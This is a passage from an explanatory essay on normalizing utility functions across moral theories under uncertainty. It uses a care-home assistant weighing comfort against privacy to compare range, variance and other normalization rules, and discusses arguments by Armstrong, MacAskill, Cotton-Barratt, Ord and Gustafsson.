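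Sepielli objected that the choice of the maximum and minimum was arbitrary, and asked why one shouldn't equalize the gap between the mean and the maximum. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about the zero-one rule in 1970, pointing out that one could just as well give the worst option a value of 0 and make all the options' values add up to 1. When every function covers the same number of options, this is the same as equalizing the gap between the mean and the minimum. The comfort scores add up to 27 and the privacy scores to 3, so Sen's alternative gives an r of 9.

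MacAskill and colleagues argue that range normalization doesn't even give theories equal influence. In their example, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 per cent in a version of utilitarianism on which no outcome is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes one lie as bad under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism.

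Suppose a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, so the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives wide. Sophie may then lie only to save more than about 202 million people (0.01 × 20 billion / 0.99). Even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent, she would need to save more than 200. The threshold is so high because the absolutist theory puts nearly all options into two groups, so an ordinary lie covers its whole range, while an ordinary choice covers almost none of the utilitarian range, which is set by worlds Sophie will never bring about.

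The problem disappears if she scales the theories separately for each decision, as Lockhart proposed. Her only options are then lying and telling the truth, and the gap between them is 1 on each theory. Lying scores 0.99 and telling the truth 0.01, so she should lie. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls this approach "narrow" and scaling across all the decisions an agent might face "broad". It prefers the broad approach, partly because narrow scaling doesn't let a theory treat some decisions as more important than others.

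Ignoring those differences can lead to choices that are worse on every hypothesis. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that only comfort, only privacy or only company matters, and it faces three yes-or-no decisions. Saying yes to the first gains 10 points of comfort but loses 1 point each of privacy and company. The second does the same for privacy and the third for company. Under narrow scaling, the two hypotheses that favor no outweigh the one that favors yes in every decision, so the assistant says no three times. Three yeses would have gained 10 − 2 = 8 points on every hypothesis. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that maximizing expected normalized value can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent has any credence in.

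An assistant that scaled each hypothesis once, over all eight combinations of answers, would answer yes all three times. Every hypothesis would have the same range, 12, so a gain of 10 on one would outweigh losses of 1 on each of the other two.

### An odd number of stars

The result of broad scaling depends on which possibilities the range includes. Suppose the designers revise hypothesis 2 so that residents care about their privacy and, nine times as much, about whether the Milky Way has an odd number of stars. If the range covers every conceivable outcome, it rises from 1 to 10 for hypothesis 2. Assuming the range for comfort is still 10, r falls from 10 to 1 and the assistant chooses plan A. The residents lose their privacy because of a preference that no plan can satisfy or frustrate. If the designers had added the preference about stars to the comfort hypothesis instead, privacy would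 have gained relative weight.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calculates the range from the expected utilities of the policies the agent could follow, which he called "a bit less stupid" than using the best and worst things that could happen. The assistant can't affect the number of stars, so the preference about them adds the same amount to every policy's expected utility. That amount cancels when the assistant subtracts the lowest value from the highest, and r returns to 10.

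This doesn't help with things the agent could do but never will. If the household could buy an elephant by going without heating, a strong enough wish for an elephant could widen the range of the privacy hypothesis and reduce the weight of privacy, even though no sensible assistant would buy one. Another remedy is to use familiar outcomes as the fixed points. *Fair Utilitarianism*, by Fleurbaey and Zuber, describes scaling with a "good" option set at one and a "bad" option set at zero, and notes that these are generally the best and the worst. If the designers used plans A and B as the fixed points for both hypotheses, r would be 3 and the assistant would choose plan A, but someone would have to justify using those plans.

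### Measuring from a random policy to the best one

Armstrong prefers mean-max normalization, which equalizes the gap between the best policy and the average one, where the average is the utility expected from a policy picked at random. He reasons that the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the world from a random result to the best one, so the size of that improvement is a natural unit. An agent that would otherwise act at random would also give up at most this much utility to learn what to maximize. He sees no comparable meaning in the worst policy, so he sees none in mean-min normalization, which equalizes the gap between the average and the worst.

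The five plans have an average comfort score of 5.4 and an average privacy score of 0.6.

| Rule | Gap for comfort | Gap for privacy | r | Average for plan B (plan A is 7.20) | Credence in privacy needed to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.84 | above 23.1% |
| Mean-max | 4.6 | 0.4 | 11.5 | 8.26 | above 20.7% |
| Mean-min | 5.4 | 0.6 | 9 | 7.56 | above 25% |

All three rules choose plan B at the actual credence of 28 per cent. At 22 per cent, only mean-max would.

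Armstrong also worries that counting the worst outcome leaves the agent open to extortion. Suppose a firm that profits from plan A threatens to publish the residents' medical records if the assistant ignores its letters. Ignoring them is now a sixth policy, with a comfort score of 5 and a privacy score of −1. This doubles the range for privacy, so range normalization gives privacy less weight (r falls from 10 to 5) and the assistant chooses plan A.

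Mean-max normalization doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that acted at random would sometimes ignore the letters. With six equally likely policies, the gap between the mean and the maximum is about 4.67 for comfort and 0.67 for privacy. This lowers r from 11.5 to 7, and the assistant again chooses plan A. Armstrong concedes that range normalization has the best formal properties of the methods he compares, partly because adding a copy of an existing policy doesn't affect it.

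### Top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories

*Statistical normalization methods* rejects both mean-max and mean-min because they treat mirror-image theories differently. On a top-heavy theory, nearly all options are close to the best and a few are terrible, while on a bottom-heavy theory, nearly all are close to the worst and a few are wonderful. Suppose each theory covers 20 options, and the top-heavy one assigns 1 to 19 of them and 0 to the last. Its mean is 0.95, which is 0.05 below its maximum. The bottom-heavy theory reverses these values, so its mean is 0.05, which is 0.95 below its maximum. Mean-max therefore gives the top-heavy theory a scale factor 19 times as large. Mean-min gives the bottom-heavy theory the larger factor, by the same ratio, and range normalization gives both theories the same factor.

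The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the care home. Suppose we add the exact opposite of hypothesis 2, on which residents want the staff to be able to check on them at any time. If the assistant gave the two hypotheses equal credence, they should presumably cancel out, so that only comfort affects the decision. But the gap between mean and maximum is 0.4 for privacy and 0.6 for its opposite, so mean-max gives privacy one and a half times as much weight.

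*Statistical normalization methods* says that this might be acceptable if there were a reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare triumphs, but finds none. A designer who wants an agent to be especially careful about disasters it can't undo could give those disasters lower values in the utility functions. Mean-max gives a hypothesis extra weight just because most of the options are nearly as good as the best, whether or not the worst option does lasting harm.

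### Replacing the random policy

Armstrong later criticized the random policy himself in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). It isn't clear whether a random policy chooses evenly among outputs or among outcomes, and the two can give different averages if several outputs lead to the same outcome. A random policy also includes options that aren't sensible under any hypothesis, such as ignoring the firm's letters.

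He suggested measuring from a random-dictator lottery instead. The agent imagines drawing one hypothesis at random, according to its credences, and following the policy that is best on that hypothesis. The scale factor of each hypothesis is one divided by the gap between the utility it assigns to its best policy and the utility it assigns to this lottery. Since the lottery includes only policies that are best on some hypothesis, the firm's threat no longer has an effect.

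In the care home, the dictator chooses plan A with probability 0.72 and, with probability 0.28, whichever plan is best for privacy. Plans B, D and E tie for best on privacy, so suppose the dictator picks B among them. The gap is then 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 for comfort and 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 for privacy. This makes r about 1.17, and the assistant chooses plan A. It would still choose A if the dictator picked D or E, since r would be about 1.94 or 3.89.

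Armstrong points out that this method appears to count credence twice. The dictator usually follows the more probable hypothesis, so that hypothesis has a smaller gap and gets a larger scale factor, which the agent then multiplies by its higher credence. With two hypotheses, this squares the odds. The assistant considers comfort about 2.6 times as likely as privacy, but when it chooses between plans A and B, comfort counts for about 6.6 times as much. Any group of hypotheses that roughly agree with one another gets a similar boost. Armstrong considered some fixes but found that they all had continuity problems, and he wasn't sure how much the double counting mattered.

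## Equalizing the spread of values across options

Range normalization depends only on the highest and lowest of the five comfort scores. If plans B, C and D were all as comfortable as plan A, r would still be 10. Three other rules use the value of every option. They come from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, in which Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare six rules and tentatively settle on variance normalization.

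Variance is the average squared difference between an option's value and the mean. Variance normalization divides each utility function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so that every hypothesis has the same variance. The comfort scores are 10, 7, 5, 5 and 0, with a mean of 5.4. Their squared differences from the mean are 21.16, 2.56, 0.16, 0.16 and 29.16. These average 10.64, so the standard deviation is about 3.26. The privacy scores have a mean of 0.6, a variance of 0.24 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Dividing the first standard deviation by the second gives an r of about 6.66. That is below the threshold of 7.71, so the assistant chooses plan A.

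Mean absolute difference normalization equalizes the average gap between two options. Across the ten pairs formed by the five plans, the comfort gaps add up to 44 and the privacy gaps to 6, so r is about 7.33. The last rule equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, which is the average distance between an option and the middle one in the ranking. The median comfort score is 5, and the distances from it add up to 12. The median privacy score is 1, and the distances from it add up to 2, so r is 6.

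| Rule | Comfort | Privacy | r | Average for plan B (plan A is 7.20) | Credence in privacy needed to choose B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-max | 4.6 | 0.4 | 11.5 | 8.26 | above 20.7% | B |
| Range | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.84 | above 23.1% | B |
| Mean-min | 5.4 | 0.6 | 9 | 7.56 | above 25% | B |
| Mean absolute difference | 4.4 | 0.6 | 7.33 | 7.09 | above 29.0% | A |
| Variance (standard deviations shown) | 3.26 | 0.49 | 6.66 | 6.90 | above 31.1% | A |
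| Deviation from the median | 2.4 | 0.4 | 6 | 6.72 | above 33.3% | A |

Privacy gets less weight in the lower half of the table because every plan sits at one end or the other of the privacy scale, which makes the standard deviation almost half the range. Two plans are in the middle of the comfort scale, so its standard deviation is only about a third of the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call functions like privacy "bipolar", and the absolutist theory in Sophie's case is another example. All three new rules give bipolar theories less weight than range normalization does. They also treat a theory and its exact opposite alike, so the two would cancel out at equal credence. Median deviation gives bipolar theories slightly less weight than the other two rules do, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't find intuitions about such examples clear enough to choose between the rules.

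### What an equal say is supposed to achieve

The paper's standard for judging these rules is the principle of equal say, which is meant to be neutral about which moral theory is correct. Whatever the theory, someone who is very confident in it should not generally end up doing things that are very bad according to it. A person who is nearly sure of average utilitarianism will end up doing such things if she scales it to match total utilitarianism in a one-person world. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) adopts much the same principle for trained agents, under the name "proportional say".

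As stated, the principle is too vague to determine a single rule. Leicht (2023) claims that it supports a method that makes each theory's values add up to the same total, as if every voter had the same number of points to distribute. If the worst plan is worth 0 under each hypothesis, this method gives an r of 9, as Sen's alternative did, and the assistant chooses plan B.

Sepielli objects that one can't be unfair to a theory. Perhaps someone is "unfair to Kantianism" if her credence in it is too low, but if her credence is right, she isn't being unfair when other theories outweigh it in the calculation.

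How much this matters depends on what the designer intends the normalization to establish. If she uses variance normalization to set r at 6.66, she could believe that privacy is worth 6.66 comfort points under hypothesis 2. She could believe only that 6.66 is a fair figure to act on, whatever the true figure is. Or she could think that there is no true figure and that 6.66 is a reasonable convention.

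Sepielli's objection is most damaging if 6.66 is supposed to be the truth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. MacAskill and colleagues argue in their book that it doesn't. They compare a utilitarian view that counts only humans with one that also counts each animal as half a human. An empty world is worth 0 on both views, and a world with 100 humans seems to be worth 100 on both. Adding 800 animals leaves the value at 100 on the first view and raises it to 500 on the second. If these are the only three options, range normalization cuts the value of the 100 humans on the second view to 20, and variance normalization cuts it to about 22. Yet someone who starts to care about animals has no reason to think humans matter less than before.

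Another of their examples is Meursault, who stops believing first that art has value, then that other people's interests give him any reason to act, and finally that his own happiness matters. We would naturally say he believes that less and less is at stake. If normalization revealed the true stakes, he would have to think that whatever he still valued became more important with each loss, until the last one, when all the value would vanish at once.

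The designer could instead defend using 6.66 as a fair procedure, even if she knew that privacy was really worth 9 comfort points. The paper compares this with limiting the influence of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would otherwise settle every social decision. But the agent would then sometimes knowingly choose the worse option. With a true r of 9, plan B is better by 0.28 × 9 − 0.72 × 3 = 0.36 comfort points, and the assistant would still choose A. That might be acceptable if it protected against fanaticism, but no hypothesis in this example is fanatical, and the residents don't benefit.

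The case for giving theories equal say is stronger when there is no true exchange rate between them, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only for this situation. As an example of two theories that may have no common scale, they give utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. On both theories, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so one might try to equate the value of saving one life across the theories. The resulting exchange rate, however, depends on the women's age. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, a rate of 9. If they are 64, it is worth about 0.54 to the prioritarian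 and still 9 to the utilitarian, a rate of about 17.

Theories that share a scale should keep it. If the designers split hypothesis 2 into two versions and know that privacy matters twice as much on one as on the other, normalizing the versions separately would erase that difference. MacAskill and colleagues would put both versions on their common scale and equalize the variance of the whole group with that of the comfort hypothesis.

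### Equal distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments meant to turn equal say into a definite rule. One is geometrical and treats a utility function as a point whose coordinates are the values of the options, so comfort is the point (10, 7, 5, 5, 0). A hypothesis that ranks all five plans equally has five equal coordinates and never affects a decision. The points for all such hypotheses form a straight line. Multiplying any other utility function by smaller and smaller numbers brings it closer to this line and reduces its influence. On this argument, a hypothesis's say is therefore measured by its distance from the line, and equal say means making that distance the same for every hypothesis.

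With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the nearest indifferent point has the mean in every position. The distance for comfort is the square root of the summed squared differences, √53.2 or about 7.29. For privacy it is √1.2, or about 1.10. Each distance is the standard deviation multiplied by √5, because there are five options. Equalizing the distances therefore equalizes the variances, and r is 6.66. (The paper leaves out the factor of √5, which makes no difference because it is the same for every hypothesis.)

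Other ways of measuring distance give other rules. If we add up the absolute differences between coordinates, the nearest indifferent point has the median in every position. This gives the median-deviation rule, with distances of 12 and 2 and an r of 6. If we count only the largest difference, the nearest indifferent point lies halfway between the best and worst values. This gives range normalization, with distances of 5 and 0.5 and an r of 10. Mean-max and mean-min don't correspond to any distance of this kind, because a function and its mirror image are always equally far from the line.

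These three distances belong to an infinite family. The others come from raising each difference to some power, adding up the results and taking the corresponding root. The first power gives the summed distance, the second gives the Euclidean one, and the largest-difference measure is the limit as the power grows. In the care home, r is about 7.51 with the third power, which favors plan A, and about 8.03 with the fourth, which favors plan B. The assistant therefore can't use the geometrical argument to choose a plan until someone picks a power.

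Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct here. Its advantage is that no other member of the family treats all directions in the space alike. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) offers some support by proving that only one Riemannian metric, the ordinary distance on a round sphere, respects the natural symmetries of the space of utility functions. But every Riemannian metric is by definition Euclidean over very short distances, so the theorem excludes the summed and largest-difference measures by assumption.

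### Equal power to change the decision

The other argument is based on voting power, the probability that a person's vote decides an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Voters have one vote each, but hypotheses have different credences, so the argument is about what happens when the agent adds a tiny amount of credence to one hypothesis.

Let S be the averaged utility function the agent would otherwise act on, and let T be the normalized utility function of the hypothesis in question. After the agent moves a small credence p to T, it acts on (1 − p)S + pT. Suppose T favours plan A over plan B. The change can reverse the agent's ranking of the two plans only if S favours B by less than about p times the gap between them on T. If the agent knows nothing about S, doubling that gap doubles the chance of a reversal. The sum of these chances over all pairs of options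 is proportional to the mean absolute difference. So if equal say means an equal probability of changing the decision, the right rule is mean absolute difference normalization, and r is 7.33.

A reversal also matters more when the gap is larger. Under utilitarianism, it is much less important to be right about pricking someone with a pin than about letting a million people die. Multiplying the probability of each reversal by the resulting gain according to T accounts for this. Each pair's gap then enters twice, through the probability and through the gain, so the total depends on squared gaps and is proportional to the variance. In the care home, the squared comfort gaps add up to 266 and the squared privacy gaps to 6. The square root of 266/6 is 6.66, as before.

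Measuring the gains requires a unit, so the argument seems to assume what it is supposed to determine. The paper's solution is to require that gains be measured on the same scale the agent uses to make decisions. Under the paper's assumptions, variance normalization is the only rule that meets this requirement and gives every hypothesis the same expected gain.

The proof makes five assumptions about two prior probability distributions. One distribution, P, covers the sets of options the agent might face. The other, Q, covers the normalized values that theories might assign to those options, and it represents the agent's ignorance about S.

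- Smoothness: Q has no sudden jumps. This makes the chance of a reversal proportional to the gap when p is small.
- Symmetry between options: shuffling the labels of the options doesn't change the probabilities in Q. This makes the proportion the same for every pair.
- Independence: under P, the presence of one option in a decision gives no information about which others are present. This allows the proof to weight each pair by how often its two members come up.
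- Density: Q's probability density is zero almost nowhere, which ensures that the total chance of a reversal isn't zero.
- Boundedness: the chance of a reversal, divided by p, stays below a limit whose average over decisions is finite. This keeps the totals finite.

The argument depends mainly on smoothness, symmetry and independence, and symmetry is the hardest to accept. If the only close contests were between plans A and B, the two versions of the argument would agree on an r of 3, because the gap between those plans is 3 for comfort and 1 for privacy. Equal power in the paper's sense is an average over imaginary rival hypotheses, but a real agent usually knows something about which contests will be close. The care-home assistant knows that its only other hypothesis is comfort, which puts plan A 3 points ahead of its nearest rival, so a tiny credence in privacy would not affect its choice.

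Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalization partly because it is the only rule that both arguments support. The voting argument is better because it explains why deviations are squared, while the geometrical argument assumes the squaring by choosing Euclidean distance. Neither argument shows that the agent will choose well, and Gustafsson's objection about sequences of choices that turn out worse on every theory also applies to variance normalization.

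### Voters who exaggerate

Voting theorists ask of any electoral system whether voters can gain by lying, and the same question applies here because the argument treats hypotheses as voters. Suppose the home's residents submit their own scores for the five plans, and the assistant normalizes each resident's scores before adding them up. Under range normalization, a resident who cares only about comfort can report plan B as 0 instead of 7. This raises her influence on the choice between A and B from 0.3 to 1 without changing her scores for the other plans.

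Variance normalization penalizes exaggeration more, because pushing scores towards the extremes raises the standard deviation that the assistant divides them by. If the resident thinks that any two plans are equally likely to be in a close contest, she can't do better than to report her true scores. But if she expects the contest to be between A and B, she should put A at the top, B at the bottom and the other three exactly halfway between. The gap between A and B then rises from 0.92 standard deviations to 3.16, and her scores no longer show how she ranks C, D and E.

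So voters do best by reporting their values honestly only if they share the same beliefs about which options are in contention and those beliefs match the weights the rule uses. Voters in real elections rarely agree about which options are in contention. Range normalization also rewards exaggeration, but a resident who exaggerates under it can still give an opinion on the remaining plans, so it may work better in practice.

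MacAskill and colleagues answer a similar complaint about another voting rule by pointing out that theories aren't agents, so they can't conceal their rankings of options. A person who misstates a theory's ranking to herself deceives only herself. This is a good answer when the designers write the hypotheses, but it fails when the utility functions come from residents, relatives or staff who know how the assistant will use them.

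### How much each option counts

An average over options requires a weight for each option. The calculations so far have given each plan a weight of one fifth, but nothing about the care home justifies equal weights. If the assistant gives plan E a weight of 3/7 and the other plans 1/7 each, variance normalization produces an r of about 8.15 instead of 6.66. The assistant then chooses plan B, even though the only change is the weight of a plan it will never adopt.

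Such a set of weights is called a probability measure. It assigns a nonnegative number to every set of options and 1 to the whole set, and the number for two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their separate numbers. With a measure, the agent can also average over infinitely many options, and the designers can divide one option into several without changing its total weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the agent's fundamental prior as the measure, meaning the credences it had before it received any evidence. This prior never changes, so the scale stays fixed. If the measure were instead the agent's current credences about which options it will face or choose, r would change as the agent learned and made decisions. They worry that the agent could then be required to choose an option while knowing that, having chosen it, it would wish it had chosen another. When the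 functions belong to different people, their priors may differ, and the agent has to use one prior for everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that this is not an additional drawback, because no method can combine people's preferences coherently, while respecting unanimous preferences, if those people disagree about probabilities.

One can still object that the prior is arbitrary. The paper's answer is that every decision-maker has some fundamental prior, and that this is enough to define the variance. But this doesn't justify using any particular prior, and the designer of an artificial agent must also specify its prior over options. The same prior at least applies to every hypothesis, though a designer could still favor one hypothesis by giving more weight to options that suit it.

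The choice of measure matters especially for the variance when some options are extreme, because squaring magnifies large differences. In Sophie's case, range normalization prevented her from lying unless she could save about 202 million people. Suppose a tenth of all options involve lying, and that on utilitarianism nearly every option is one life better or worse than the average, except for a one-in-a-trillion share that is ten billion lives better or worse. Those rare options raise the standard deviation from 1 life to about 10,000. With 1 per cent credence in the absolutist theory, Sophie may then lie only to save more than about 337 people, so she still may not lie to save her family. If she removes the rare options, or uses deviation from the median instead of the variance, she may lie to save one person. Variance normalization therefore gives the sensible answer in this example only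 if the most extreme worlds have an extremely small measure.

The variance can be infinite. Suppose there are infinitely many options, with option n having a measure of 2⁻ⁿ and a value of 1.5ⁿ. The mean is the sum of 0.75ⁿ, which is 3, but the average squared value is the sum of 1.125ⁿ, which is infinite. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would remove all the theory's influence, so the agent would ignore it because its stakes were too high. MacAskill and colleagues reply that range normalization does worse, since it can't be applied to any theory without a best or worst option, while the variance is finite for many unbounded theories. It is finite whenever the measure of extreme options falls quickly enough as their values grow. In the example above, the mean absolute difference and the deviation from the median are both finite, because they require only that the average absolute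 value be finite.

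## What happens when the options change or the agent learns

An agent using any of the six normalization rules calculates its scale factors from a list of options, so changing the list can change which option it chooses. Suppose inspectors forbid plan E, which the assistant was never going to choose. Under range normalization, r falls from 10 to 5, just as it did when plan E's comfort score rose to 5. The assistant then switches from plan B to plan A.

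Suppose instead that plan E stays on the list and two more contractors offer to run the home in exactly the same way. Range normalization still gives an r of 10. Under variance normalization, the two copies act like giving plan E a weight of 3/7. This raises r from 6.66 to 8.15, and the assistant switches from plan A to plan B. One extra copy would raise r to about 7.62, just short of the threshold of 7.71. The table gives r and the chosen plan for all six rules.

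| Rule | Five plans | Without plan E | With two more copies of plan E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 (B) | 5 (A) | 10 (B) |
| Mean-max | 11.5 (B) | 6.5 (A) | 21.5 (B) |
| Mean-min | 9 (B) | 3.5 (A) | 5.4 (A) |
| Mean absolute difference | 7.33 (A) | 4.25 (A) | 9.8 (B) |
| Variance | 6.66 (A) | 4.09 (A) | 8.15 (B) |
| Deviation from the median | 6 (A) | 3.5 (A) | 11 (B) |

The Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* mentions one possible repair, which is to ignore every option that is worse than another on some hypothesis and no better on any. In the care home, this leaves only plans A and B, so r is 3 under every rule and the assistant chooses A. But when only two options remain, every rule chooses the one with more credence behind it, regardless of how large the stakes are.

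A rule that ignores all other options when comparing two must give up some other desirable property. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses, and the names of the options don't affect its preferences. If it has just two options and the hypotheses disagree about them, swapping the names leaves its situation unchanged, so it must be indifferent. Now suppose it has three options, which hypothesis 1 ranks X, Y, Z and hypothesis 2 ranks Z, X, Y. The hypotheses disagree about X and Z, and also about Y and Z. If a third option can never affect the comparison of two others, the agent is indifferent between X and Z and between Y and Z, and therefore between X and Y, even though both hypotheses rank X above Y.

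One commenter on the post would rather give up the assumption about names, because real options have an internal structure that relabelling ignores. The commenter also complained that anyone could rig the scale against a theory by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to that theory. Designers who drop the assumption still have to decide which differences between options matter, and by how much.

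### Copies, opposites and irrelevant details

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong checked five of the rules for three properties. A rule should give a hypothesis and its exact opposite the same scale factor. Adding a copy of an existing policy should not change the scale, and neither should splitting a situation into two versions that differ only in a detail irrelevant to every hypothesis.

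| Rule | Treats opposites alike | Unaffected by copies | Unaffected by irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |

The last column covers a case where the assistant doesn't yet know which choice it will face. It is equally likely to have to choose among the five plans or only decide whether to switch on the heating, which adds 4 points of comfort and doesn't affect privacy. It will find out which before it acts. A policy specifies in advance what it will do in each case, so there are ten policies. Across them, the variance is 3.66 for comfort and 0.06 for privacy, which gives an r of 7.81, and the assistant's policy is to choose plan B if it faces the five plans.

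Suppose the heating manual is equally likely to have blue or black ink. A policy can respond differently to the two colours, so there are twenty policies. Many of them switch on the heating for one colour but not the other, which brings their expected comfort closer to the mean. The variance for comfort falls to 3.16, r falls to 7.26, and the assistant chooses plan A. Under range normalization, r is 14 in both cases, because the best policy for comfort always switches on the heating and the worst never does.

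Armstrong considers this a big worry because an agent could no longer pick out the relevant facts and think only about those. It would have to consider details such as the colour of ink in a proposal or the height of the next animal it sees. The worry is serious for an agent that gives every policy equal weight. Designers could avoid it by giving most of the weight to policies that ignore such details, but they would need to know in advance which details were irrelevant.

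Similarly, designers who know that three contractors are offering the same plan can keep r at 6.66 by dividing plan E's original weight among the three offers. Gustafsson replies that this works only when more specific versions of an option replace it. A new option may instead happen to have the same value as an existing one on every hypothesis, and the two together then have more prior weight than the existing one had alone.

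Range normalization does best in Armstrong's comparison, but it can be hard to apply. A reader of his post pointed out that an agent often can't list all its possible policies, and that someone might exploit an agent that tried. The reader suggested instead normalizing by some kind of variance, which the agent can estimate from a random sample. Such a sample gives a poor estimate of the range if the best and worst policies are rare.

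### Scaling one decision at a time

Scaling the hypotheses separately for each decision, as Lockhart proposed, avoids surveying every possible option. But an appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves, using three options and three hypotheses, that any such rule can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.4) | Theory 2 (credence 0.3) | Theory 3 (credence 0.3) |
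|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the agent has only two options, normalization gives 1 to the option a theory prefers and 0 to the other, however large the gap between them was. Between X and Y, theories 1 and 3 prefer Y, so Y wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between Y and Z, theories 1 and 2 prefer Z, which also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. But between Z and X, theories 2 and 3 prefer X, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4. An agent that started with X could pay a small fee to swap it for Y, another to swap Y for Z, and a third to get X back.

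The same circle appears in majority voting, also because each comparison discards the strength of the preferences. An agent that scales each theory once over all three options gets averages of 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, which can't form a circle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the circle as a reason to reject scaling decision by decision, though not necessarily a decisive one.

They prefer broad scaling, which equalizes the expected range or variance over all the decisions the agent might face, but it is much harder to calculate. Suppose the choice among the five plans makes up half of the decisions the assistant expects to face. If the other half are about meals, with a comfort range of 4 and no effect on privacy, the expected ranges are 7 for comfort and 0.5 for privacy, so r is 14 and the assistant chooses plan B. If the other half are about medical records, with a privacy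 range of 1 and no effect on comfort, the expected ranges are 5 for comfort and 1 for privacy, so r is 5 and it chooses plan A.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that a person will very often have little idea where an option lies in the whole distribution. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, and that which rules people should try to follow is a separate question. But the assistant's designers need a value for r. They would have to estimate it from a guess about the assistant's future work, then choose between plans A and B based on that guess.

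### Plans that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson has a stronger objection to scaling each decision separately that also applies to acting on the most probable theory, the rule he once defended. In his main case, an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon favour one of them. Suppose its credence in the favoured theory will rise to 0.6. The agent will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other.

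With only two options, normalization makes the choice depend only on the agent's credences, so the risky option always wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose theory 1 is true. Before the argument arrives, the agent's own credences then imply a 60 per cent chance that the argument will favour theory 1. Always taking the risky option therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always taking the safe one. The same holds if theory 2 is true. The agent can therefore tell in advance that it will follow a plan that is worse than always taking the safe option, whichever theory is correct.

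More generally, if the new argument shifts the agent's credence by ε, the risky plan is worth 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4. Gustafsson compares the plans on one theory at a time, so the two theories' numbers don't need to share a unit, and scepticism about intertheoretic comparisons is no reason to reject the result.

Gustafsson also gives a case without the perhaps odd feature that the news determines which options the agent faces. The agent first hears the argument, and then an unrelated random event decides which of two choices comes up. In each choice, the safe option is worth 6 on both theories, and the risky one is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other. An agent that follows the more probable theory takes the risky option when that theory favours it and the safe option otherwise. If the argument shifts its credence by 0.1, this plan is worth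 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option.

One can also question the 60 per cent figure. Before hearing the argument, the agent thinks the argument is equally likely to favour either theory, so perhaps the agent should evaluate plans using even odds. Gustafsson replies with a case where maximizing expected value would fail this test even if the theories shared a unit. An agent that learns from evidence should expect the evidence to favour the truth more often than not, and even odds don't reflect this.

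The premise most open to doubt is that a choice shouldn't depend on options the agent can no longer take. An agent that rejects this premise could normalize once, over complete plans, before hearing the argument. The four possible plans have the same range of values on both theories, and the plan of always taking the safe option has the highest average. Gustafsson objects that nothing makes the starting point special, and that an agent following a plan chosen on its favourite theory would have to ignore later moral evidence.

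The complaint about ignoring evidence doesn't apply to an agent that fixes only its scale factors at the start. After hearing the argument, the agent still raises its credence in the favoured theory to 0.6. But if the units count equally, the risky option averages 3.4 and the safe one 4, so the agent chooses the safe one. It has to remember only the number it derived from earlier options, not the options themselves. An artificial agent also has a natural starting point, which is when its designers deploy it.

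Gustafsson himself points out that any fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, even an arbitrary one. The agent's initial value for a plan is Σᵢ pᵢkᵢ · Eᵢ(plan), where pᵢ is its initial credence in theory i, kᵢ is the scale factor, and Eᵢ is the expected value of the plan if theory i is true. A plan that is worse than another on every theory has a lower total. If the agent updates its credences by Bayes' rule and keeps the same kᵢ, choosing the best option after each piece of news carries out the plan with the highest total.

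Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value may still be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, unless rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory. For the care home, this is a good argument for keeping r fixed, but it doesn't help us choose its value. An assistant that always uses r = 3 and one that always uses r = 10 both pass Gustafsson's test but choose different plans.

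Credences that vary between options cause a similar conflict. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) let an agent lower its credence in a theory when assessing an action for which that theory's predictions are unreliable. They show that the agent can then fail to prefer one action to another even when every theory ranks it higher. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, a statistical reversal that can come from combining groups, and not necessarily as a fault.

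### Rescaling after each update

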